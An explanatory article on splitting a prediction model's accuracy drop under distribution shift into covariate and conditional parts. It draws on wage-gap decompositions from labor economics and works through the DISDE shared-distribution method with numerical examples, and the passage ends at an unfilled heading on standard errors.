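# Decomposing distribution shift into covariate shift and conditional shift

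## Performance drops, covariate shift and conditional shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the population a prediction model was trained on and the population it is later used on. A prediction model estimates an outcome, such as whether a person has a job, from measured features such as age, and its accuracy often falls when it is used on a different population. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model to predict employment using census records from West Virginia. Its predictions were correct for 70% of people in West Virginia and 61% of people in Maryland. Maryland may have more people of the kinds whose employment is hard to predict, or people with the same recorded features may find work at different rates in the two states. Decomposition methods divide such a drop in accuracy between these two explanations.

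A drop of nine points is not unusual. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, collected 15 prediction tasks on tabular data (rows and columns, as in surveys and medical records) and measured the drop for a well-tuned standard model on each. The smallest drop was 1.25 percentage points, for predicting income in a new geographic region. The largest was 34.49 points, for predicting whether students at new schools would answer their next question correctly. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a statistically significant gap, so the range doesn't show how often a model can move to a new population without a drop in performance.

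### Loss, performance drop and conditional risk

Call the population behind the training data the source, P, and the population of use the target, Q. X stands for the measured features of a case, Y for its outcome and f for the model. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) scores one prediction against what actually happened. The simplest version charges 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average over a population is the error rate. The performance drop is the expected loss on the target minus the expected loss on the source:

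E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] − E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

A positive number means that the model does worse on the target. Both terms use the same model, without retraining. Cai et al. and Gardner et al. also compute the source figure on cases held out from training. A model usually does better on its training cases, and that advantage would otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the shift. The definition covers any loss averaged over individual cases, so it excludes measures such as the F1-score, whose value depends on a whole batch of predictions.

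To say what changed between P and Q, one splits the joint distribution of features and outcomes into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

The first factor is the mix of cases, and the second is the distribution of the outcome among cases with given features. The target distribution factors the same way, into Q(X) and Q(Y|X). This factorization follows from the rules of probability, so it holds whether the features cause the outcome, result from it, or are only correlated with it.

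The same split carries over to the loss. The conditional risk is the model's expected loss among cases with given feature values:

R_P(x) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y) | X = x]

and likewise R_Q(x) on the target. The expected loss on the source is the average of R_P(x) over the source's mix of cases, and the expected loss on the target is the average of R_Q(x) over the target's mix. So a drop can come from different weights on the feature values, from different risks at those values, or from both.

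Conditional risk summarizes the distribution of outcomes at a given x. The model always makes the same prediction at x, so if R_P(x) and R_Q(x) differ, the outcome's relationship to the features must differ there. But P(Y|X) can also change without changing this model's risk under this loss. For example, if a model chooses among three diagnoses, one of the two it didn't predict at x may become more common and the other equally less common, which leaves the error rate unchanged. Conditional risk is also defined only for feature values that occur in the population, so R_P and R_Q can be compared only on the common support, the values found in both. Cai and colleagues compare them on an artificial "shared distribution" concentrated there.

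### Covariate, conditional and label shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of X. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), a survey, gives the example of customers buying different things in different seasons while fraudsters behave the same way. A fraud model then receives a different mix of purchases from the one it was trained on, but the probability that a given kind of purchase is fraudulent stays the same.

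Many authors speak of covariate shift only when P(Y|X) stays fixed. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* drops this condition, and a decomposition has to drop it too. Under the strict definition, covariate shift and conditional shift could never occur together, so no performance drop would need to be divided between them. In the wider sense, covariate shift means that the mix of cases changed, whether or not P(Y|X) also changed.

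Conditional shift is a change in the distribution of Y given X. It is also called Y|X shift, outcome shift, concept shift or, especially for changes over time, concept drift. Liu, Wang and colleagues give an example in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, where the prevalence of a disease depends on unrecorded lifestyle factors. Patients in two regions may have identical charts, but more of them fall ill in the region with less healthy habits.

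Whether a change counts as conditional shift depends on what X contains. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* classifies the COVID-19 pandemic as concept drift because hospital admissions shifted sharply toward higher-risk patients, which disrupted models that forecast hospital occupancy. But if X already captures what makes those patients high-risk, part of that change is covariate shift.

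Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed, so cases with a given outcome look the same as before but make up a different share of the population. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses pneumonia as an example. Because the disease causes the symptoms, an outbreak can increase the number of patients without changing the symptoms they have. Suppose that 80% of people with pneumonia cough and 10% of everyone else does. If one person in a thousand has pneumonia, the probability that someone with a cough has it is 0.8%. If one in twenty has it, that probability is about 30%. The share of people who cough also rises, from 10.1% to 13.5%. An analyst who splits the data into P(X) and P(Y|X) would therefore find both covariate shift and conditional shift, while one who splits it into P(Y) and P(X|Y) would find only a change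 in P(Y).

According to Gardner and colleagues, the shift in almost all real settings is an unknown mixture of the three. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that even a flu season need not be a pure label shift, because while more people fall ill, mutations and partly effective vaccines may also change the symptoms.

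Faulty records can produce both covariate shift and conditional shift without any change in the population. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. A mismatch between two database tables enters zero activity for subscribers who listen every day. The recorded activity levels fall, which is covariate shift. Subscribers with a recorded zero now include many contented listeners, so a zero no longer predicts departure as strongly as it did, which is conditional shift in the recorded data.

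### A two-group example

Suppose X takes only two values, a and b, and the model makes one prediction for each group. Its error rate in a group is then the share of that group whose outcome is the opposite of the prediction, so a change in that rate is a change in P(Y|X).

| | Group a | Group b | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the source | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Share of the target | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
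| Error rate on the source | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| Error rate on the target | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

The figures in the last column are weighted averages:

Source: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14

Target: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38

The performance drop is 0.38 − 0.14 = 0.24, and both shifts contribute to it. Group b, which was already the harder group, has grown from one fifth of the population to three fifths, and the model errs more often than before within each group. We can't tell from the two overall error rates how much of the drop each shift caused. For that we need a population in which only one of the shifts has happened, and neither the source nor the target is one.

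### Detecting a shift and measuring its cost

It is much easier to establish that the distribution changed. With a fair number of cases from each population, a standard statistical test would detect the growth of group b without any outcomes from the target. But a change in the mix raises the error rate only to the extent that it puts more weight on cases the model gets wrong. If the model had erred equally often in both groups, no change in the mix would have affected the error rate.

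*Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of methods for detecting shift, observed that distributions shift constantly in practice, often harmlessly. Podkopaev and Ramdas construct two simulated cases. In one, features that were spread evenly across their space become concentrated in one corner, while the rule linking them to the outcome stays the same. In the other, one of two well-separated classes shrinks from 70% of cases to 30%. Any test would detect both changes given enough data, yet a model that separates the classes well on the source still does so on the target.

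On real data, detectors can raise alarms even when accuracy improves. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) ran 15 existing detectors on 14 datasets, using models pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. They called a shift harmful if it reduced accuracy by more than about 4.8 points. On Adult Income, a standard census dataset, accuracy rose by 9.4 points on the shifted data, yet 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm every time. Their own proposed monitor raised no alarm there, but it almost always gave a false alarm on a bank-marketing dataset where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, just under their threshold. They attribute the problem to an unavoidable limitation of this type of monitor, which responds to weight moving anywhere, although the loss of accuracy depends on how much weight moves into the region where the model errs.

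The opposite failure, in which a test on the features misses a real drop in performance, is worse. If the two groups in the example had kept their shares of 0.8 and 0.2 while the error rates rose, the test would have found no difference. Conditional shift alone does not change the distribution of X, so Nguyen and colleagues put it outside the scope of their monitor. Leest and colleagues also note that engineers watch measures of feature drift even though these correlate only weakly with actual performance losses. For example, a fault that blanks out a whole group of columns may hardly affect performance, while a short delay in updating one feature does serious harm.

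If outcomes from the target are available, one can test directly for a rise in loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed such a test for continuous use. It raises a warning once the evidence shows that the target loss exceeds the source loss by more than a chosen tolerance, and it keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm below a set level. In the two-group example, it would flag the rise from 0.14 to 0.38 but would not identify the cause. It could also miss a harmful change in the relationship between features and outcome if an easier mix of cases offset the added loss, whereas attribution would find that change. Overall accuracy can also hide a decline within part of a population. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) imagine a model of hospital readmission that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. This small gap may conceal a severe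 decline for some group of patients.

Attribution therefore needs more data than detection does. It requires features and outcomes from both populations, and enough similar cases across the two. Outcomes can take time to observe, as when a lender waits months to learn who defaults, so a decomposition often explains a drop well after it began. Some practitioners estimate only the effect of covariate shift and attribute the rest of the drop to conditional shift. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), written for banks whose credit scores no longer separate good borrowers from bad as sharply as they did, first checks whether a change in the mix of borrowers accounts for the decline and attributes the remainder to the model's own degradation. With this method, any error in estimating the first effect also distorts the estimate of the second.

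Separating the two shifts is useful because they require different repairs. When only the mix of cases has changed, the relationship in the source data still holds, and Cai and colleagues suggest reweighting those data to resemble the target or collecting more of the kinds of cases the source lacked. When the relationship itself has changed, giving old cases more weight reinforces a pattern that no longer holds, and the modeler may need new outcomes from the target or a feature missing from the original data. The distinction is also relevant to a long-standing argument for causal predictors, which are models that use only the outcome's direct causes. That argument assumes that the distribution of the outcome given its causes stays the same across populations.

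## How labor economists split a wage gap

Demographers and labor economists split gaps between populations long before anyone did it for prediction models. One town may have a higher death rate than another because its residents are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. Men may earn more than women because they have more experience, or because employers pay them more for the same experience. In both cases, the analyst combines the characteristics of one population with the death rates or pay of the other to calculate an average that neither population has.

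### Differences between rates

In 1955, Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for splitting the difference between two groups' rates into two parts. As Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023) explain in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, one part is due to the groups' composition and the other to their specific rates, meaning the rates within each category of age, sex or race. The composition part is the difference in each category's share times the average of the two groups' rates in that category, summed over all categories. The rate part is the difference in each category's rate times the average of the two groups' shares, summed in the same way.

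An error rate is a rate too, so the formula also works for the earlier two-group example, where a model's error rate rose from 0.14 to 0.38:

Composition: 0.15 × (0.4 − 0.8) + 0.40 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.10

Specific rates: 0.60 × (0.2 − 0.1) + 0.40 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.14

The growth of the harder group accounts for 0.10 of the drop, and the higher error rates within the groups account for 0.14. The calculation needs only shares and rates, so an analyst can do it without individual records. But it becomes unwieldy by hand with three or more variables, and the analyst must first divide a continuous variable, such as years of experience, into bands.

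### The regression decomposition

Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, and Blinder (1973), in *Wage Discrimination*, used regression instead. Suppose that regressions of hourly pay on years of experience give these two lines:

Men: pay = 10 + 1.0 × experience, with average experience of 12 years

Women: pay = 9 + 0.8 × experience, with average experience of 10 years

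A least-squares line passes through the averages of its group, so men earn 22 on average and women earn 17. To split the gap of 5, we need to know what women would earn on average if employers paid them according to the men's line. With 10 years of experience, that is 10 + 1.0 × 10 = 20. The gap then divides at 20:

22 − 17 = (22 − 20) + (20 − 17) = 2 + 3

The figures 22 and 20 both come from the men's line and differ only in experience. Economists call the difference of 2 the explained part, or the composition effect. The figures 20 and 17 are both for 10 years of experience but come from different lines. Their difference of 3 is the unexplained part, or the wage structure effect. Of that 3, 1 comes from lower starting pay and 2 comes from earning 0.2 less for each of the 10 years.

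In symbols, write a for a line's intercept, b for its slope and x̄ for average experience, with M for men and W for women. Adding and subtracting a_M + b_M x̄_W, the women's average on the men's line, gives

gap = b_M (x̄_M − x̄_W) + [(a_M − a_W) + (b_M − b_W) x̄_W]

With more features, each one has its own slope and contributes a term of the same form to both parts.

We could also have used the women's line to predict what men would earn, which gives 9 + 0.8 × 12 = 18.6. The explained part is then 18.6 − 17 = 1.6 and the unexplained part is 22 − 18.6 = 3.4. The two versions differ by 0.4 because men have two more years of experience and also earn 0.2 more per year of experience, and these two differences combined give 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. This amount is included in the explained part when we use the men's line and in the unexplained part when we use the women's line. A three-part version reports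 it separately as an interaction.

| Version | Explained | Unexplained | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's line | 2.0 | 3.0 | – |
| Women's line | 1.6 | 3.4 | – |
| Average of the two lines | 1.8 | 3.2 | – |
| Three-part | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

Averaging the two lines splits the interaction equally, as Kitagawa's formula does. Kitagawa also had a three-part version. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the regression method in which the outcome is binary and all the features are categorical.

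### The choice of reference group

The reference group is the group whose pay line the analyst holds fixed. The algebra gives no reason to prefer either group. According to Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, the choice has no right answer and depends on which counterfactual is worth knowing. Using the men's line shows what women would gain if they were paid on men's terms, while using the women's line shows what men would lose if they were paid on women's terms. Without discrimination, pay might follow neither line, because ending discrimination could change men's pay too. Some economists therefore use a weighted average of the two lines, or a single regression on everyone.

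The choice of coefficients can change the conclusion. Fortin and colleagues decomposed the gender gap using 2000 data from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, a long-running American survey. The gap was 0.233 log points, so men earned about 26% more than women. With men's coefficients, measured features explained 0.197 of the gap, including 0.137 from lifetime work experience. The remaining 0.036 was not statistically significant. With women's coefficients, the same features explained less, and the unexplained part was significant. A single regression on both sexes, with an indicator for sex, left 0.092 unexplained. The unexplained share was therefore 15% of the gap with men's coefficients and 39% with the single regression, although both used the same people and measured features.

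If the single regression leaves out the indicator for sex, the explained part of the wage gap comes out too large. Men have more experience and also earn more at any given level of it, so the estimated slope for experience includes some of the pay difference between men and women with the same experience.

Dividing the unexplained part among individual features requires another arbitrary choice, such as which industry to use as the baseline when a regression measures the effect of working in each of the others. When Fortin and colleagues switched the baseline from a sector that included construction and transport to one that included education and health, the contribution of industry pay differences to the unexplained part went from −0.092 to 0.014. The total unexplained part stayed at 0.036, because the change only moved amounts between the industry terms and the intercept. They argue that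 no general fix exists and an analyst should pick a baseline that makes the comparison meaningful.

### Reweighting a whole wage distribution

The regression method compares averages, but much of the interest in American wages during the 1980s was in inequality, which an average does not measure. Fitting straight lines can also mislead. Suppose that pay rises faster and faster with experience, on the same curve for men and women. A line fitted to the more experienced group will be steeper, so the decomposition will show different pay lines for men and women even though they share one curve. Fortin and colleagues cite the wealth gap between Black and white Americans as a real case, because wealth does not rise in a straight line with earnings.

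DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, avoided both problems by reweighting individual workers. They compared two years rather than two sexes, asking what the distribution of wages would have been in 1988 if workers' characteristics had stayed as they were in 1979. The 1988 sample already contains wages set on 1988 terms, so they only had to weight each worker in it so that the sample matched the 1979 mix of characteristics.

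Among men with 12 years of schooling and 10 to 30 years of experience, 47% belonged to unions in 1979 and 35% in 1988. To match the 1979 share, each union member in the 1988 sample counts 0.47/0.35 = 1.34 times, and each non-member counts 0.53/0.65 = 0.82 times. The reweighted sample is 47% unionized, but every wage in it was observed in 1988.

With many characteristics there are too many combinations to count in this way. DiNardo and colleagues instead pooled the two years and fitted a probit model, a regression for outcomes with two values, to predict which year a worker came from. The weight for a worker with characteristics x is

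weight(x) = [Pr(1979 | x) / Pr(1988 | x)] × [Pr(1988) / Pr(1979)]

This follows from Bayes' rule. The frequency of x in 1979 equals Pr(1979 | x) Pr(x) / Pr(1979), and likewise for 1988. Dividing one frequency by the other cancels Pr(x), so economists don't have to estimate how common each combination of characteristics is. The second bracket corrects for the sizes of the two samples. A 1988 worker whose characteristics were more typical of 1979 gets a weight above 1. Economists can use the weighted sample to plot the whole counterfactual distribution or compute its average, spread or any percentile.

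DiNardo and colleagues applied the method to hourly wages from the Current Population Survey, a large household survey of the United States. They measured inequality by the standard deviation of log wages, which rose by 0.072 for men and 0.090 for women between 1979 and 1988. They divided the increase as follows:

| Factor | Share of the increase, men | Share of the increase, women |
|---|---|---|
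| Fall in the real minimum wage | 25% | 30% |
| Decline of unions | 14% | 3% |
| Other worker characteristics | 14% | 26% |
| Supply and demand for skills | 22% | 19% |
| Unexplained | 24% | 21% |

Among men, the minimum wage accounted for 66% of the growth in the wage gap between the 10th percentile and the median, but none of the growth in the gap between the median and the 90th percentile. A decomposition of the average could not have shown where in the distribution the minimum wage mattered.

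The minimum wage is not a characteristic of a worker, so reweighting alone could not hold it at its 1979 value, which was higher after adjusting for inflation. DiNardo and colleagues replaced the part of the 1988 distribution at or below the 1979 minimum with the corresponding part from 1979, adjusted for changes in the workforce. They assumed that the minimum affected neither employment nor wages above it, and considered these assumptions conservative. They placed the cutoff at $3.00, rather than at the legal minimum of $2.90, because an unusual number of workers reported earning exactly $3.00. With this cutoff, the minimum wage explained 25% of the increase for men and 30% for women. With the cutoff at $2.90, it explained only 10% and 15%, though it was still important at the bottom of the distribution.

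The order in which they introduced the factors also mattered. When they started with supply and demand and ended with the minimum wage, the minimum wage explained less, because fewer low-paid workers would have been near it if demand for their work had held up. The share due to unions rose from 14% to 21% for men. The minimum wage and unions together explained about 38% of the increase for men in either order, so their combined share is better established than the split between them.

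### From wages to losses

To turn a wage decomposition into a decomposition of a performance drop, replace each worker's wage with the model's loss on one case, and replace the two groups of workers with the source and the target. The average wage at given characteristics then becomes the conditional risk. The explained part becomes the covariate term, and the unexplained part becomes the conditional term. If we hold the source's conditional risk fixed, as we held the women's line fixed, the two terms are

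Covariate term: E_Q[R_P(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)]

Conditional term: E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_Q[R_P(X)]

The two terms sum to the performance drop because E_Q[R_P(X)] cancels. This quantity is the loss the model would have on the target's mix of cases if the source's conditional risk still applied, and it corresponds to the 18.6 in the wage example. In the two-group example it equals 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22, so the covariate term is 0.08 and the conditional term is 0.16, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 under Kitagawa's averaging.

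Reweighting suits losses better than fitting a straight line does. A classifier typically errs most on borderline cases and less on clear cases of either kind, so its loss may rise and then fall as a feature increases, and a straight line would fit that pattern badly. Reweighting can estimate the middle quantity directly from the losses on source cases, and a domain classifier can replace the probit model for the year.

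Both methods need comparable workers in the two groups. Fortin and colleagues give the example of immigrants, whose wages may depend on their age at arrival, which has no counterpart for people born in the country. Some occupations of 2000 also did not exist in 1980. Regression can extrapolate to such workers, but reweighting can't, because the other group has nobody like them to reweight. Fortin and colleagues describe a method by the economist Hugo Ñopo that computes the explained and unexplained parts only among comparable workers and reports the contribution of everyone else separately.

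### The dispute over the unexplained part

Oaxaca interpreted the gap in coefficients between men and women as an estimate of discrimination. Blinder ultimately attributed 70% of the wage gap between white and Black men, and the whole gap between white men and white women, to discrimination. He reached these figures by combining structural wage equations, which include features such as schooling and occupation that partly result from a person's own choices and opportunities, with reduced-form equations, which leave such features out. The two kinds of equation had very different implications for the gaps, so the share attributed to discrimination depended on what the analyst controlled for.

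One objection is that the measured features omit things that employers pay for. IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination* defines the structural effect, another name for the unexplained part, as differences in the returns to both observable and unobservable variables. The unexplained part can also include differences in the amount of an unmeasured skill. Suppose the men in the wage example have more of a skill that no survey records, and employers pay both sexes equally for it. If the men's advantage is worth 1 an hour, the true unexplained part is 2 rather than 3. If the women have more of the skill, the true unexplained part is greater than 3.

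The measured features may result from discrimination, so the explained part of the gap may include some of its effects. The women in the example may have two years' less experience because employers turned them down for jobs. The 2 that the decomposition attributes to experience would then also be an effect of discrimination. Fortin and colleagues make this point about occupation, and add that women who expect discrimination may invest differently in their education. Some economists therefore control only for characteristics people had before they entered the labor market. That keeps discrimination by employers from shaping the controls, but leaves more of the legitimate differences between workers unmeasured.

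So the unexplained part can be larger or smaller than the effect of discrimination, and better data would not entirely settle the matter. In a later essay, *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women*, Oaxaca asks whether people can even agree on which qualifications are relevant to pay. People will want to control for occupation if they see it as a free choice, but not if they see it as a product of discrimination.

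Fortin and colleagues set out the conditions for interpreting the unexplained part as a difference in how the two groups' pay is set. The groups must overlap in their characteristics, both measured and unmeasured. One group's pay rules must also be a realistic alternative for the other. This condition fails if changing the rules for one group would alter pay for everyone. Abolishing unions, for instance, would probably change non-union workers' wages too. Finally, among people with the same measured characteristics, unmeasured characteristics must have the same distribution in both groups, a condition known as ignorability. Ignorability still allows abler people to get more schooling, as long as the pattern is the same in both groups.

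Under these conditions, the unexplained part of the gap has the form of a treatment effect. For unions, it is the average difference between what members earn and what they would earn as non-members. But ignorability fails if people join unions for unmeasured reasons that also affect their pay, and DiNardo and colleagues acknowledge that this probably led them to overstate the effect of unions. Ignorability can also fail when comparing men and women, because only people with jobs have wages, and the kinds of people who take jobs may differ between the sexes.

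Fortin and colleagues doubt that a wage decomposition by sex or race can be interpreted causally, even when ignorability holds. Nobody chooses or assigns these characteristics the way a worker can join a union. Sex and race can also influence schooling, experience and occupation, so controlling for those features removes part of the effect one wants to measure.

Using a conditional term only to describe a prediction model's losses requires none of these causal assumptions. But concluding from it that the process behind the outcome has changed requires ignorability, because a different mix of some unmeasured feature could produce the same term.

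## Splitting a performance drop by reweighting to a shared population

The two-term split of a performance drop depends on E_Q[R_P(X)], the average of the source's conditional risk over the target's mix of cases. Singh and colleagues use this split as the starting point of their framework. Computing the average requires the source risk R_P(x) at every feature value that occurs in the target, and some of those values may never occur in the source. Suppose the target in the two-group example also had a third group, c, with no members in the source. Then R_P(c) would be undefined, and so would any average that includes it. Swapping the roles of the two populations doesn't help, because the source may have groups that the target lacks.

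Reweighting is also unreliable when a group is rare in the source but common in the target. If group c made up 1% of the source and 30% of the target, each of its source cases would get a weight of 30, and a few of them could change the estimate substantially.

Cai and colleagues designed DISDE (distribution shift decomposition) to address this problem. They compare the two conditional risks on a third, shared distribution S, which contains only feature values found in both populations. They then separately measure the change in performance from the source distribution to S and from S to the target distribution.

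### The shared distribution

Let p(x) and q(x) be the frequencies of the feature values x in the source and the target, or their densities if the features are continuous. The shared distribution has the density

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The sign ∝ means we compute the right-hand side for every x and then divide by the total, so the shares sum to 1. A value absent from either population gets a share of zero. If x is much rarer in the source than in the target, then p(x) + q(x) is close to q(x) and the fraction is close to p(x). A value is therefore common in the shared distribution only if it is common in both populations. If the two populations have the same mix, the shared distribution has that mix too.

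In the two-group example, group a makes up 0.8 of the source and 0.4 of the target, and group b makes up 0.2 and 0.6:

Group a: 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.267

Group b: 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.150

Dividing each by their sum, 0.417, gives shares of 0.64 and 0.36.

The formula comes from causal inference. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, studied comparisons between two groups, such as patients who received a treatment and patients who didn't. They weighted each patient by the probability that someone with the same characteristics belongs to the opposite group. This gives more weight to a patient who could easily have been in either group than to a treated patient of a kind that doctors almost always treat. These "overlap weights" stay between 0 and 1, whereas the more common method divides by the probability of being in one's own group, so its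 weights grow without limit as that probability approaches zero. Li and colleagues also proved that, if outcomes have the same variance in both groups, overlap weights give the estimated difference the lowest large-sample variance of any weights that give the two groups the same mix of characteristics.

The overlap population has a natural meaning for doctors because it consists of patients for whom current practice includes both treatment options. The shared distribution in a prediction problem is more artificial. For example, a distribution shared between West Virginia and Maryland doesn't describe the population of any real state. Cai and colleagues call the shared distribution fictitious and use it to interpret the performance drop. Other densities would also meet the common support requirement, though most of those they tried gave similar results.

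### The three terms

The performance drop is E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)]. We can add and subtract two averages over the shared distribution, E_S[R_P(X)] and E_S[R_Q(X)]. Both exist, because every value in the shared distribution occurs in both populations. The drop then equals the sum of three differences:

Source-to-shared term: E_S[R_P(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)]

Conditional term: E_S[R_Q(X)] − E_S[R_P(X)]

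Shared-to-target term: E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_S[R_Q(X)]

The sum telescopes because each average over S appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only the two end terms. In the source-to-shared and shared-to-target terms, the mix of cases changes while the conditional risk stays fixed. These two add up to the covariate term. In the conditional term, the conditional risk changes while the mix stays fixed.

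For the two-group example, the four averages are as follows:

| Mix of cases | Conditional risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Source | R_P | 0.80 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.140 |
| Shared | R_P | 0.64 × 0.1 + 0.36 × 0.3 = 0.172 |
| Shared | R_Q | 0.64 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.308 |
| Target | R_Q | 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.380 |

The source-to-shared term is 0.032, the conditional term is 0.136 and the shared-to-target term is 0.072. They sum to the drop of 0.24, and conditional shift accounts for about 57% of it.

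A large source-to-shared term means the model does worse on the kinds of cases both populations contain than on the source as a whole. In the employment example, the term would be large if Maryland had more of the people whose employment was already hard to predict in West Virginia. The term is also large if the source has many easy cases that the target lacks.

A large conditional term means that, among the kinds of people common in both states, the model errs more often in Maryland than in West Virginia on people with the same recorded features. The term can be negative, since a change in the relationship between features and outcome may happen to make the model more accurate.

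A large shared-to-target term means that the target has many cases of kinds that are rare or missing in the source, and that the model does badly on them. The term doesn't show why the model does badly. These cases may be hard for any model, the model may have been trained on too few of them, or their outcomes may depend on the features differently than they would have in the source. Only the last would be conditional shift, but DISDE counts the whole term as covariate shift. For group c, which the source lacks entirely, no amount of data from the two populations could separate these explanations.

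The split between the two covariate terms is less meaningful. In the example, group b's share rises by 16 percentage points from the source to the shared mix, and by another 24 from the shared mix to the target. Under the source's risks, group b's error rate is 0.2 higher than group a's, so the first increase raises the overall error rate by 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032. Under the target's risks, the gap is 0.3, so the second increase adds 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072. The shared-to-target term is therefore larger partly because the gap between the groups is wider under the target's risks. Cai and colleagues call the distinction somewhat arbitrary and suggest treating the two terms as similar when diagnosing a model.

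The two covariate terms can still have opposite signs. In a supplementary experiment, Cai and colleagues trained an employment model on people of all ages and compared its accuracy on people aged 25 or under with its accuracy on people aged 18 or over. The shared distribution consists roughly of people aged 18 to 25, whose employment is hard to predict because some are still in school. Accuracy fell from the younger population to the shared one, because few people under 18 have jobs and their employment is therefore easy to predict. It rose again from the shared population to the older one. These changes mostly cancel when the two terms are added.

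The same experiment also shows that a rise in loss need not reflect a flaw in the model, since some cases are unpredictable for any model. Cai and colleagues therefore also decomposed regret, which is the model's loss minus the loss of a better model fitted to the population in question. From the shared population to the older one, the model's accuracy improved but its regret grew. Older people were easier to predict, but the model gained less from this than a model trained on that population did.

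### Estimating the terms

An analyst needs a trained model and a sample of cases with features and known outcomes from each population. The target sample can be far smaller than the one needed to train a new model. The estimation has six steps:

1. Compute the model's loss on every case and average the losses within each sample. These averages estimate E_P[R_P(X)] and E_Q[R_Q(X)].
2. Pool the two samples, and let α be the fraction of pooled cases that come from the target.
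3. Train a domain classifier to predict from the features whether a case comes from the target. Let π(x) be the probability it gives for a case with features x.
4. Give each source case the weight w_P(x) and each target case the weight w_Q(x), where

   w_P(x) = π(x) / [(1 − α) π(x) + α (1 − π(x))]

   w_Q(x) = (1 − π(x)) / [(1 − α) π(x) + α (1 − π(x))]

5. Compute the weighted average loss in each sample, which is the sum of weight times loss divided by the sum of the weights. These averages estimate E_S[R_P(X)] and E_S[R_Q(X)].
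6. Subtract neighboring averages to get the three terms.

Suppose first that the samples are equally large. To turn the source's mix into the shared mix, each source case needs a weight proportional to s(x)/p(x), which is proportional to q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). That ratio is the probability that a case with features x, drawn from an equal mixture of the two populations, came from the target, so the classifier's output is the source case's weight. A target case gets one minus that probability, so the cases in each sample that look most like the other population get the most weight.

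With unequal samples, Bayes' rule gives π(x) = αq(x) / [αq(x) + (1 − α)p(x)], which depends on how many cases the analyst collected from each population. Substituting this into the weight formulas gives w_P(x) = [1/(1 − α)] · q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) and w_Q(x) = (1/α) · p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). The constants 1/(1 − α) and 1/α cancel when we divide each sample's weights by their sum, so the normalized weights don't depend on α.

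Suppose we have 1,000 source cases and 250 target cases from the two-group example, so α = 0.2. The target contributes 100 of the 900 cases in group a and 150 of the 350 in group b. An accurate domain classifier then gives π(a) = 100/900 and π(b) = 150/350.

| | Source, group a | Source, group b | Target, group a | Target, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 800 | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| Errors by the model | 80 | 60 | 20 | 75 |
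| π(x) | 0.111 | 0.429 | 0.111 | 0.429 |
| Weight | 0.417 | 0.938 | 3.333 | 1.250 |
| Weighted cases | 333.3 | 187.5 | 333.3 | 187.5 |
| Weighted errors | 33.3 | 56.3 | 66.7 | 93.8 |

After weighting, both samples contain the groups in the same proportions, 64% and 36%. The weighted error rate is 89.6/520.8 = 0.172 in the source and 160.4/520.8 = 0.308 in the target. Both rates match the averages over the shared distribution above.

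If we had used π(x) and 1 − π(x) as weights without the correction, the two samples would still have matched each other, but with 51% in group a and 49% in group b, and the conditional term would have been 0.149 instead of 0.136. As the source sample grows relative to the target sample, the uncorrected shared mix moves toward the target's mix, so collecting more source data would change the result even if neither population changed. The correction reduces precision, because the uncorrected weights are the overlap weights that Li and colleagues proved to have the lowest variance.

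### Held-out data

Like the prediction model, the domain classifier needs testing on cases it wasn't trained on. If it has memorized its training cases, it gives source cases a π near 0 and target cases a π near 1, even where the populations overlap. Nearly every weight is then close to zero, and the weighted averages depend on the few cases the classifier didn't memorize.

Cai and colleagues use cross-fitting because setting aside a separate sample for the domain classifier would waste scarce target data. They divide the data into folds, train the classifier on all folds but one, compute the weights for the remaining fold, and repeat until every case has a weight from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. In the employment experiments, they trained the model on 80% of the source data and ran the decomposition with three folds on the other 20% and all of the target data.

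Analysts can also overuse the target sample. If they read the decomposition, change the model and test it again on the same target cases, the new result may be too favorable. Cai and colleagues expect this effect to be negligible in most reasonable uses, but note that repeated use could invalidate the conclusions.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

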